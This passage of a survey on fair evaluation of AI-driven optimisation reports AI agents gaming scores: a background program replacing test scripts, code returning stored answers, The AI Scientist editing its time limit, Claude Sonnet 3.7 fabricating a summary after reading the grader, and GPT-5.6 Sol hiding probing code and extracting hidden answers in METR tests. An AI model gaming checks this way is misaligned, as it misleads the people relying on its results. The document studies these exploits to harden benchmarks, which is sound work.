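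Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that share less of their testing code. After hardening, the success rate across 77 tasks fell from 50% to 39% for hinted attacks and from 39% to 17% for unhinted attacks. The evaluators also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. The most successful attack left a program running in the background that replaced the test script when it appeared. This attack still worked in 73% of attempts after hardening, down from 87%.

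Some tasks have no secure test in their current form. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The evaluator runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so secure deletion and ordinary deletion look the same.

### Separate processes and whole-program timing

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built defences into their benchmark, *CANN Bench*, from the start. It covers 53 operations on Huawei's Ascend processors, specialised chips for neural networks. The evaluator runs each operation in a new process, so that nothing one leaves in memory can affect the next. Developers can see 20 test cases per operation, and the leaderboard adds 80 hidden ones with other array sizes and number formats. A kernel that relied on one array size or on positive inputs would probably fail some of them.

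CANN Bench also uses the processor's profiler to record the time of every kernel, and its evaluator gives credit for speed only if it can attribute the run to the candidate's own kernel. A candidate that returned a stored answer or left the work to a ready-made library would lose that credit. Under the default weights, compiling is worth 20 points, correct answers 30 and speed 50, so such a candidate could still get 50 points if this were the only rule. Separate submission rules forbid both practices.

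Gao and colleagues can't yet observe all streams reliably, so they restrict programs that use several, and a person still has to inspect any submission that contains pre-compiled code. NVIDIA's benchmark bans additional streams altogether. Both stream restrictions exclude some legitimate kernels that would run faster with several streams.

The evaluator can protect its clock by running it in a separate process from the candidate. If they share a process, even a new one, the candidate can replace the timing functions. The evaluator starts the clock, sends the inputs, and stops the clock when it has received the complete output, so the measured time includes work done on another stream, in a background thread or in an object that postpones its calculation. To prevent the candidate from reusing stored answers, the evaluator should send new inputs each time and check the outputs from the timed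 runs.

This method also times the transfer of data between the processes. If a transfer takes 5 ms and a kernel takes 0.1 ms, doubling the kernel's speed reduces the total from 5.1 to 5.05 ms, a 1% difference that ordinary noise could hide. The evaluator can reduce the problem by sending a large batch of different inputs at once and having the kernel process them all before it returns anything.

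Running a complete AI model with the new kernel is a more realistic test because it measures the gain a user would get. If the kernel accounts for 10% of the model's running time, doubling its speed makes the whole model about 5% faster. A false 374-fold speed-up in the same kernel would imply an 11% gain, but the model's total running time would include the time that the kernel's timer missed. This test is too slow and insensitive to rank thousands of candidates, but it can check the winner before anyone adopts it.

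## The dispute over whether AI chip placement was compared fairly

A chip can contain millions of standard cells, small circuits that each perform a simple operation, and often hundreds of macros, which are much larger ready-made blocks such as memories. Designers place the macros early, and their positions limit where the cells can fit and how the wires can run. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could place macros in under six hours and match or beat human experts on power, performance and area. Other researchers then ran Google's public code and got worse results with it than with older methods. The two sides still disagree about whether those runs were a fair test.

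### The proxy cost

Google's method, now called AlphaChip, divides the chip into a grid, and a neural network places one macro at a time in the centre of a grid cell. The environment then adds the standard cells. To save time, it handles them in clusters, which it moves by simulating attraction between connected parts and repulsion between overlapping ones. Finally, it calculates a proxy cost, where lower is better:

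R = wirelength + γ · density + λ · congestion

The wirelength term estimates the length of each connection as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its endpoints. A wire joining points at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 4) counts as 3 + 4 = 7. The program averages these lengths over all connections and divides by the chip's width plus height. The density term is the average density of the fullest 10% of grid cells. The congestion term estimates how many wires compete for the same space and averages the worst 5% of values.

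The weights γ and λ strongly affect what the search optimises. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) found that the *Nature* paper gave both as 0.01, while Google's public code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. Google engineers advised Cheng and Kahng's team to use 0.5 for both. In the team's runs on Ariane, an open-source processor, wirelength averaged 0.106 and the other two terms averaged 0.528 and 1.047. With these averages, wirelength makes up 12% of the total when both weights are 0.5 and 87% when both are 0.01.

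### From the proxy to a finished layout

A commercial design tool has to place every cell, route the wires and adjust the circuit before engineers can measure the real result. They then compare routed wire length, standard cell area, power consumption and timing. They measure timing by worst negative slack, which is how late the slowest signal arrives, and total negative slack, which adds up the lateness of all late signals.

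Fully evaluating a placement takes too long to repeat during training, so learning-based placers commonly use a quick estimate of wire length, as *DiversePlace* (2026) explains. AlphaChip's proxy adds density and congestion but has no term for timing or power. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a follow-up to the Google work, reports that approximations such as clustering the cells save a lot of time without significantly harming the feedback. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that placement quality also depends on factors such as power delivery, and favours learning the reward from experts' layouts.

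The final measurements are also noisy. Cheng and colleagues placed Ariane six times with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and sometimes keeps a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. The proxy cost stayed between 0.751 and 0.755, but total negative slack ranged from 56 to 230 nanoseconds, so comparing one layout per method gives weak evidence about timing.

Google's team reported results measured after an approximate routing step, while Cheng and colleagues measured theirs after the tool had finished routing and optimising the circuit.

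### Does a lower proxy cost mean a better chip?

The table shows some of the 2023 results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor:

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Worst delay (ps) | Total delay (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 1.021 | 36.8 | 185 | 1,041 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.921 | 30.9 | 156 | 1,840 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.346 | 33.0 | 252 | 6,723 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.022 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
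| Human expert | 1.275 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

The human layout's proxy cost was 25% higher than AlphaChip's, but the finished design needed 30% less wire and its worst delay was about half as long. An optimiser that ranked layouts only by proxy cost would reject the human layout. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost but a longer total delay than AlphaChip, so a lower proxy cost does not always produce a better chip.

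Cheng and colleagues also took 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with proxy costs below 0.9 and checked whether the proxy ranked them in the same order as the final measurements. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. They called the correlation poor, at 0.257 for wire length and 0.048 for power, which means the proxy ordered about 63% of pairs correctly for wire length and 52% for power.

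Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that a weak positive correlation is normal for a proxy in machine learning. They object that the test used one circuit made with an old manufacturing process, and that the 0.9 cutoff excluded most of the critics' own results. They add that costs did correlate with final quality for AutoDMP, an NVIDIA placer with a similar proxy.

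Fifteen layouts are too few to decide between these descriptions. If the rankings were unrelated, chance would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The cutoff may have weakened the correlation, but it doesn't fully explain why the correlation was weak. The six methods tested on Ariane had proxy costs ranging from 0.752 to 1.453, yet the proxy ordered only 7 of the 15 pairs of methods correctly by wire length. In a later journal paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng and colleagues again found a weak correlation.

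These results concern the proxy score that the optimisers worked towards, not whether the runs were compared fairly. They show that a search can improve this score without improving the chip, but they don't identify a specific error that AlphaChip learned to exploit. The score leaves out part of the goal, much as the boat race's score left out finishing the course.

An optimiser did exploit its score in another chip-design project. In *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to develop a general method for improving circuits on reconfigurable chips. One early program passed hundreds of tests by recognising its inputs and returning stored solutions. Inputs with no stored solution exposed this. In a separate trial on choosing between alternative circuit implementations, exact optimisation improved the estimated score but could make the physical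 design worse.

### The critics and Nature's investigation

Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined the results of Cheng and colleagues with those of *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished study from inside Google. He concluded that AlphaChip was slower than simulated annealing and commercial software, produced worse results than either, and lagged behind human designers. He also criticised the *Nature* paper for withholding important steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. Goldie and colleagues reply that neither study is a valid test of their method. They say that an internal Google committee found the claims in *Stronger Baselines* unsupported by its data, and that they gave the committee scripts that produced better AlphaChip results than the study reported.

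Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own method, and Kahng is the senior author of RePlAce, one of its rivals. Goldie and colleagues accuse Markov of failing to disclose that he co-wrote *Stronger Baselines* and held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software.

According to Goldie and colleagues' timeline, *Nature* attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 saying it was investigating, and began a second peer review. The journal finished the review in April 2024, then published an addendum and removed the note that September. They quote a *Nature* editor as concluding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". This supports the published paper but is not a new comparison of placement methods under equal conditions.

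### Initial positions from a commercial tool

AlphaChip's public code takes as input an initial position for every macro and standard cell. In the 2023 tests, these positions came from Cadence's commercial tools. AlphaChip's neural network doesn't receive them, but an earlier step uses them to group the standard cells into clusters. Cheng and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper didn't mention this. In their tests, simulated annealing used the same clusters, so it was compared with AlphaChip on equal terms in this respect. RePlAce and the human experts received no initial positions.

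To measure the effect, Cheng and colleagues replaced the positions with useless ones, putting every part of Ariane at a single point. They did this with three different points. AlphaChip's final wire length was 10.3%, 7.2% and 8.2% shorter with the real positions than in these three runs.

Goldie and colleagues object that stacking all the parts together makes the clustering step produce meaningless groups. They instead skipped the step that uses the positions and set the clustering program to make more evenly sized groups. On one block of a TPU, Google's AI chip, wirelength was 5,176 with the positions and 5,133 without them. Total negative slack was slightly worse without them, at −2.583 instead of −2.466. They conclude that the positions don't matter and say Google has stopped using them.

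Random variation could explain much of the original gain. In 18 other AlphaChip runs on Ariane, wire length had a standard deviation of 5.5%, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 8%, about the size of the reported gains. All three gains share the same reference run, so a lucky result in that run would inflate all of them. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of AlphaChip and longer training, they no longer found the benefit. The evidence now suggests that the positions don't have a large effect in the current code, but it can't show how much they helped in the original *Nature* runs.

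### Pre-training

AlphaChip can train on other circuits before it places a new one. For the *Nature* paper, Google's team pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks. Cheng and colleagues did no pre-training in their 2023 evaluation. Goldie and colleagues compare this to testing AlphaGo before it had ever seen a game of Go. In their own test on Ariane, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to come close to the result it reached in 6 hours with pre-training.

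Cheng and colleagues answered that Google had not released the 20 blocks or the code for pre-training. They also quoted a statement in the public code's documentation that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues say the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training only means running the method on several circuits.

Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, which made a more direct test possible. In their updated study, Cheng and colleagues trained it further on each test circuit and also pre-trained models of their own. In one set of tests, a model pre-trained on seven altered copies of a circuit took about as long to reach a good layout of the original as a model trained from scratch. But on a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while Google's model and the team's own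 pre-trained model both succeeded. Google's model also produced the better final layout of the two.

Pre-training can therefore make a large difference on at least some circuits, as Goldie and colleagues argue. Cheng and colleagues still found that simulated annealing and human experts produced better results overall. A fair comparison should count the computation used for pre-training, divided among the chips that benefit from it, and should treat the simulations used to train an accelerator search's predictor the same way.

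### Computing resources and training time

For the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip trained on 16 GPUs while 512 processes collected experience by placing macros. In their 2023 tests, Cheng and colleagues used 8 GPUs and 26 collectors. Goldie and colleagues argue that the smaller setup probably harmed the results, and cite a Google study in which more GPUs gave better layouts. But that study tested no more than 8 GPUs, so it doesn't show how much layouts would improve with 16.

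Cheng and colleagues tried to compensate for their slower hardware by training for longer. Google's published training run on Ariane took 14 hours at 2.3 steps per second. Theirs ran at 0.9 steps per second, so they allowed about 36 hours. They also kept the same number of examples in each training batch.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. AlphaChip had fewer resources in the 2023 study than in the *Nature* paper, which weakens the study as a reproduction. But it had more than the methods it was compared with in the study, so a relative shortage of computing power can't explain its losses to them. On Ariane, AlphaChip ran for 32 hours on 8 GPUs and 192 CPUs, while simulated annealing ran for 12.5 hours on 320 CPU threads and Cadence's placer took about three minutes on 8 threads.

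Goldie and colleagues also say that Cheng and colleagues stopped training too early. Of the four training runs with published curves, two were still improving when they ended, and the other two had become unstable partway through. The updated study doubled the number of training iterations from 200 to 400, used 256 collectors, and allowed several attempts before counting a run as a failure. These changes answer much of the criticism, but the study still used 8 GPUs and so didn't reproduce the original hardware.

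### Test circuits and manufacturing processes

Google tested AlphaChip on TPU blocks for manufacturing processes below 7 nanometres, while Cheng and colleagues used 45 and 12 nanometre processes in 2023. Goldie and colleagues explain that routing problems appear at lower densities on newer chips, so older chips may need different weights in the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues tried three combinations of weights on two older academic circuits, but not on a modern chip, and simulated annealing had the lower proxy cost every time.

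Each side also complains that it can't check the other's results. Most of the circuits in the *Nature* paper are private. Goldie and colleagues say that Cheng and colleagues did not provide the processed circuit files for the 45 nm tests despite more than ten requests, and the 12 nm files are private.

Ariane is public, and both sides have used it, but it may be too easy a test. When Cheng and colleagues randomly swapped macros of the same size, the final wire length rose by 16% on Ariane and 34% on BlackParrot. Placing macros badly would therefore increase wire length less on Ariane.

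For their updated study, they converted Google's public 7 nm version of Ariane into a standard format and made it larger by copying the circuit. They also moved their other circuits to ASAP7, an open process model for academic research. Simulated annealing beat AlphaChip on the 532-macro version of Ariane, in both proxy cost and estimated wire length. This weakens the objection that the result depends on old manufacturing processes. But four copies of one processor are less varied than a real chip with 532 macros, so the result may not carry over to TPUs.

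### How well each side set up the rival methods

Simulated annealing also has settings that affect its results. Cheng and colleagues added two kinds of move that the *Nature* team had not used and ran 320 searches in parallel. Their version had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip on all 17 older academic circuits. They improved it further in the updated study, and outside researchers reproduced its results. A fair comparison would give AlphaChip similar tuning, as with accelerator searches.

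The versions of the other rivals are also in dispute. Cheng and colleagues say the *Nature* team used a version of RePlAce that its developers later abandoned. Goldie and colleagues say they consulted Kahng about the settings before publication, and point out that AlphaChip beat RePlAce even in the 2023 study. Cheng and colleagues confirm that AlphaChip won narrowly on the modern circuits, although RePlAce won on all 17 academic ones.

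Goldie and colleagues also object that the 2023 study used commercial software released years after their method. Cheng and colleagues reply that two versions of Cadence's placer were available before the *Nature* paper, and they added results from both to the updated study.

Google's best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial software is a blind test from May 2020. Engineers ranked finished layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Ranking layouts by final quality avoids the problems with the proxy cost. But Goldie and colleagues do not report how much time or tuning each method received, and they say software licences prevent a public comparison.

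Google has also used AlphaChip for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of TPU. This is strong evidence that its layouts, unlike the accelerator designs that nobody could build, are legal and useful. Google's use of AlphaChip doesn't show whether another method would have done better with the same resources. Communications of the ACM reports that it asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and did not receive them.

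### A test that could settle the dispute

The table sets out what a fair comparison would need and which parts already exist:

| Disputed condition | Fair comparison | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Initial positions | Run every method with and without them, using several seeds | Public tests on AlphaChip and a private test on one TPU block |
| Pre-training | Use public practice circuits that are separate from the test circuits, and count the cost | Google's pre-trained model, but not the 20 blocks behind it |
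| Computing resources | Give every method the same budget and plot quality against time | Published running times, but no public run with the original 16 GPUs and 512 collectors |
| Convergence | Set a stopping rule in advance and report failed runs | Longer training runs with repeated attempts |
| Test circuits | Use varied public circuits for a modern process | A 7 nm Ariane and academic ASAP7 circuits, but no open TPU blocks |
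| Rival methods | Fix the versions and allow equal tuning | Public code for simulated annealing and results for three versions of Cadence's placer |
| Final quality | Put every layout through the same tool and repeat the runs | Public scripts for the complete process |

On the public circuits, the evidence favours simulated annealing over AlphaChip in proxy cost and running time. The updated study also reports significantly better final results for simulated annealing and human experts. These results don't establish how the methods would compare on TPU blocks with Google's full resources.

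An independent team could test that inside Google without publishing the circuits. It would give each method the same inputs and a stated budget, and report only how the results compared with AlphaChip's. Cheng and colleagues already published their 12 nm results as ratios to protect private data. The team would still need permission from vendors to include commercial placers, but it could start with simulated annealing and RePlAce, which are open source.

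## Automated machine-learning experiments with different seeds, budgets and time limits

Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, and in reinforcement learning the agent also tries random actions. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so the same method can give different results with different seeds. Anyone comparing two training methods has to work out how much of the difference in their results comes from the seeds.

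Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how much random seeds alone can change results. They trained TRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference. That value is probably too small, because the test covered the whole training curve and neighbouring points are not independent.

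Scores also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. With the same small network, three implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah after two million time steps. A researcher who compared the best of these with the worst could have reported a ninefold gain without changing the algorithm.

Many researchers at the time used too few seeds to notice such problems. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer, and some papers averaged only their best runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included a search for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing which seeds to report can become a multiple-comparisons problem, similar to the optimiser's curse.

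Seeds still make a large difference. In *GzDRL* (2026), researchers trained a simulated robot to hover using another common algorithm, PPO. The learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely, with everything else fixed. A repeatable result can therefore still depend on a lucky seed.

### Agents that edit training code

Language-model agents now run such comparisons by themselves. The agent edits a training script, runs it, reads the score and keeps the change if the score improved. A well-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and each training run lasts five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better.

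Fortune (2026) reported that some critics considered this little more than AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that some of those methods were not nearly as powerful. The two approaches also allow different false gains. An ordinary parameter tuner changes only the values a researcher has listed, but an agent that edits code can change anything in the file, including the seed.

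In one early run, the last change that autoresearch kept was to replace seed 42 with seed 137. The new seed happened to give a lower loss, but the method was no better. In a later session, seed 137 didn't help, and the gain from a change to the learning-rate schedule also failed to reproduce.

Most of the other gains may still be real. Adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the combined improvements cut the time needed to train nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is a useful outside check, because a lucky seed in a five-minute test would be unlikely to shorten a run of nearly two hours.

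### Paired runs

A researcher can remove some of the luck by giving both methods the same luck. In a paired comparison, each candidate run has a matching baseline run with the same seed, and the researcher averages the differences. Suppose the scores of both methods vary from seed to seed with standard deviation *s*, and the paired scores have correlation *r*. The variance of the difference is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r)

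If the seeds are unrelated, *r* is zero. With *s* = 1%, the difference then has a standard deviation of 1.41%. If *r* is 0.9, this falls to 0.45%. The last column below shows roughly how many runs of each method it would take to make a true gain of 0.5% twice as large as its standard error:

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of one difference | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 1.41% | 32 |
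| 0.5 | 1.00% | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.45% | 4 |

With only four pairs, the estimate of the standard deviation is itself poor, so a careful test would use a few more.

Using the same seed does not guarantee a high correlation. If the candidate has an extra layer, the program draws extra random numbers to set its weights, which changes every later draw, including those that set the order of the data. Separate seeds for the weights and the data order keep that order the same, but a small change early in training can still lead to a very different result. The researcher should therefore estimate *r* from a few pairs before relying on it.

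Pairing works more reliably on test items, because two models can answer the same questions. Hu and Tang scored each rewritten instruction and the one it would replace on the same items, so only items on which their results differed added noise. In their runs, the variance of the difference in score per item was about 0.03 to 0.2. At 0.1, a comparison on 64 items has a standard deviation of about 4 points. If each instruction had its own 64 items and both were 70% accurate, the standard deviation would be about 8 points.

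Reusing the same items in every round may lead the loop to reject real improvements. If the current instruction won partly by luck on those items, each later candidate has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in". They found patterns consistent with it, but it is unclear how much harm it does. When they drew new items for every round in one small exploratory test, the final result was no better.

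### Fixed seeds during the search, fresh seeds for the winner

Google Cloud's guidance for users of AlphaEvolve, the system that designed the cache policies, recommends fixing random seeds during evaluation and then checking the winners on held-out data.

With fixed seeds, an optimiser cannot raise its score by submitting the same program repeatedly and keeping the luckiest result. The guidance also recommends running each program twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match, which exposes programs that rely on their own randomness.

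Fixing the seed doesn't stop an optimiser from benefiting from luck. Any edit that changes the order of the random draws has much the same effect as a new seed, so a search that tries hundreds of such edits also tries hundreds of different draws.

A program that can read the random state can distort results much more. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes language-model agents that developed a player for the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. In one experiment, the player searched ahead in copies of the current game, which appeared to raise its rate of first-place finishes by 23.6 percentage points. The copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the search could see which items the shop would offer and how fights would end. When the copies used new seeds, the gain disappeared (−0.65 ± 1.14 points).

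The same project also had an ordinary problem with selection on seeds. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to choose it but lost 0.7 points on unseen seeds, so the researchers added a check to their process.

The evidence supports using fixed, paired seeds during the search and fresh seeds to evaluate the winner. Paired seeds reduce the compute needed to compare candidates, and fresh seeds give a fairer estimate of the winner's gain. The baseline has to run on the fresh seeds as well, or the comparison is no longer paired. If a search makes 200 training runs, ten more for the winner and ten for the baseline increase the total by only 10%.

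The agent must not see the fresh results and then continue the search, because those seeds would become part of the selection. The final test also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 36 times as many items, or about 2,300.

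### Hundreds of experiments on one validation set

Fresh training seeds don't help if the candidate has adapted to the validation data. *AIRA_2* (2026) discusses this problem in MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter machine-learning competitions. An agent may manipulate its self-reported score, or overfit by using the same validation set to guide the search and choose the final entry. A bug in its code can also inflate the score.

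The inflated scores that Hu and Tang found with small validation sets also appeared in GEPA and MIPROv2, two existing systems that improve prompts. With 16 validation items, the measured gains exceeded held-out gains by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found much less overfitting in larger experiments. Agents edited training code for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. Under ordinary instructions, their strategies overfitted very little. The larger validation sets explain much of the difference, because the standard error for a model that is 70% accurate is about 11 percentage points on 16 items but only 0.6 on 5,000.

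Bertran and colleagues also think that useful training strategies are simple. To test this, they had a language model summarise an agent's strategy in a few words and gave the summary to a new agent, which could see the training data but not the validation set or the original code. One language-model design had about 30 non-standard choices, yet a new agent reproduced its performance from a 16-token summary. A gain that came from quirks of the validation set should be much harder to pass on in such a short summary.

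To induce overfitting, the researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. The summary test flagged every exploiting checkpoint and correctly cleared 91% of the non-exploiting ones. The test might also expose a lucky seed, because the same seed would usually produce different draws in the second agent's code.

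They tested another defence called a ladder, which limits what the agent learns from each evaluation. It reports only whether the new model beats the best one so far. The results were as good as with full numerical scores, or better. The ladder also makes it possible to calculate a limit on overfitting. If the agent makes at most *T* attempts on *n* validation examples, then at the *j*th improvement the true and measured error rates differ by at most

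εⱼ = √[ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / 2n]

where *N*ⱼ is the number of possible patterns of improvements so far and δⱼ is the permitted chance that this limit fails. The first model always counts as an improvement, so with 50 attempts the seventh improvement has about 14 million possible patterns (the ways to choose 6 of the other 49 attempts). With 5,000 examples, seven improvements and a total failure chance of 5%, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh.

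A limit of 4.7 points can't confirm a gain of 1 point. It also holds only if the scoring code is correct and the agent learns about the validation set only from those yes-or-no answers.

For autoresearch, adlrocha calls the effect of running hundreds of experiments on the same validation set an open question. The failed seed change is a documented false gain, but it isn't evidence of validation overfitting. A final score on text the search never used would help settle the question.

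### Equal time, steps or arithmetic

A candidate can also beat the baseline because it trained more. An equal amount of training can mean several things, and each definition favours different changes.

Consider a language model with 50 million parameters that processes 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per training step and completes ten steps per second. In five minutes it takes 3,000 steps and sees 300 million tokens. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train such a model is

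operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 9 × 10¹⁶ operations here. The table shows how many tokens the model sees after three possible edits, assuming that the time per step grows in proportion to the arithmetic:

| Edit | Equal time (5 minutes) | Equal steps (3,000) | Equal operations (9 × 10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 million | 300 million | 300 million |
| Twice as many tokens per step | 300 million | 600 million | 300 million |
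| Twice as many parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 150 million |
| Code that completes 25% more steps per second | 375 million | 300 million | 300 million |

If every run gets the same number of training steps, an agent can double the training data by doubling the number of tokens per step. It can also double the model's size without lowering its score, although the run then takes ten minutes. Henderson and colleagues gave every algorithm two million time steps in the simulated environment. This gives the algorithms equal amounts of experience, but one can still do more computation per time step than another.

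Giving each candidate equal time accounts for all this work and rewards faster code, which saves money for anyone who pays for computing by the hour. But the result depends on the machine. The ranking may change from one GPU to another, or a candidate may win because another job slowed the baseline. A candidate can also gain by doing work before the clock starts, such as preparing the data, or by interfering with the clock, as some GPU kernels did.

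Autoresearch trains every configuration for five minutes, so it favours whichever learns most in that time on the computer used. One of its early successes was halving the batch size, the amount of data per step, which allows more updates in the same time. However, the best batch size for five minutes of training may not be the best for several hours. Testing the best configuration at the intended training length would show whether the gain lasts.

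Giving each run the same number of operations makes results from different machines easier to compare, but it doesn't reward faster code and ignores the time spent moving data through memory. A design that does little arithmetic can therefore still run slowly. An agent could also do work that the formula above doesn't count, such as using a large model to select the training data.

A researcher should compare candidates at equal amounts of the resource the user will pay for, and report the other quantities too. Readers can then see whether a win at equal time came from a faster GPU, or whether a win at equal steps took twice as long.

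### Time limits within the agent's reach

Equal budgets make experiments comparable only if the agent can't change them. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from Sakana AI that generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. When some of its experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If this had worked, the longer experiments would have had more training time than their baselines.

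It is less clear that the system broke a rule it had been given. It appears to have edited a timer inside the experiment script, the file the researchers had asked it to change. The prompts in the released code don't mention the time limit. That code enforces the limit in a separate program that runs the script, so changing the script can't extend it.

Other systems also enforce the limit from outside. *CodeScientist* (2025) runs each attempt in a container that stops it after 7,200 seconds. It instructs the agent to shorten slow experiments by using less data and noting the reduction, without changing the method. It also warns the agent not to fake parts of an experiment that it doesn't know how to build, which the paper describes as a common error. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) lets the agent set its own time limit, up to a fixed maximum.

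If a language-model provider stops responding for an hour, an agent with a fixed deadline loses an hour of work. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test in which agents build climate models, gives each run six hours and stops the clock for certain failures that the provider reports. The pauses can't exceed six hours in total, and the whole run must end within 18 hours. A cap is sensible because a training job could continue in the background during a pause, giving the agent uncounted computing time.

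*rTaste* (2026) repeats the whole experiment on a fresh machine. The second run must finish within 35 minutes, including installation and downloads, so an agent can't benefit from files left on the first machine or from untimed preparation. It can still benefit from a lucky seed unless the evaluator changes the seed for the second run.

The scoring code needs similar protection. *FML-bench* (2025) let the coding agent Claude Code read and run the evaluation files but not change them, and blocked it from altering those permissions. Google Cloud recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model altogether.

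In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), telling language models not to exploit a task made exploitation much less common but didn't eliminate it. The paper used eight kinds of task in which a model could score well dishonestly. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. The models tested are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

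### One model, three time horizons

Exploits can also distort a measurement of the agent itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention an earlier report, published in 2025 by Sydney Von Arx of METR, on models, mainly OpenAI's o3, that exploited the scoring of software tasks.

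METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used strategies the task didn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

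The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. METR's estimate is especially sensitive to this choice because cheating affected several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about such a capable model.

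Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes the work as intended. It may underestimate what the model could do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Discarding the attempts makes the estimate too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, because the remaining tasks are the easier ones. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes the checker, including by exploiting faults.

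METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two models are comparable only if both are the same for each model. The best remedy would be to repair the faulty tasks and rerun them, because the new attempts would supply the evidence on long tasks that discarding removes.

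## A benchmark that checks the configuration before it reports a score

ArchEval is a benchmark that tests how well AI agents design computer hardware. Before it reports a score, it checks both the submitted design and the conditions of the run. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 challenges that run on eight simulators. Several of these researchers also worked on AgentDSE.

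The challenges cover cache policies, memory controllers, accelerators and communication between chips. Each one fixes the workload, baseline, performance measure and hard limits. An agent can attempt it at three levels, which differ only in the help it receives:

| Level | What the agent receives | Valid results it can see |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Starter files and a ready-made way to test designs | Up to 5 or 10, depending on the challenge |
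| L2 | The simulator's source code, but no ready-made tests | 1, which ends the session |
| L3 | A description of the task and samples of the workload, but no simulator | 1, which ends the session |

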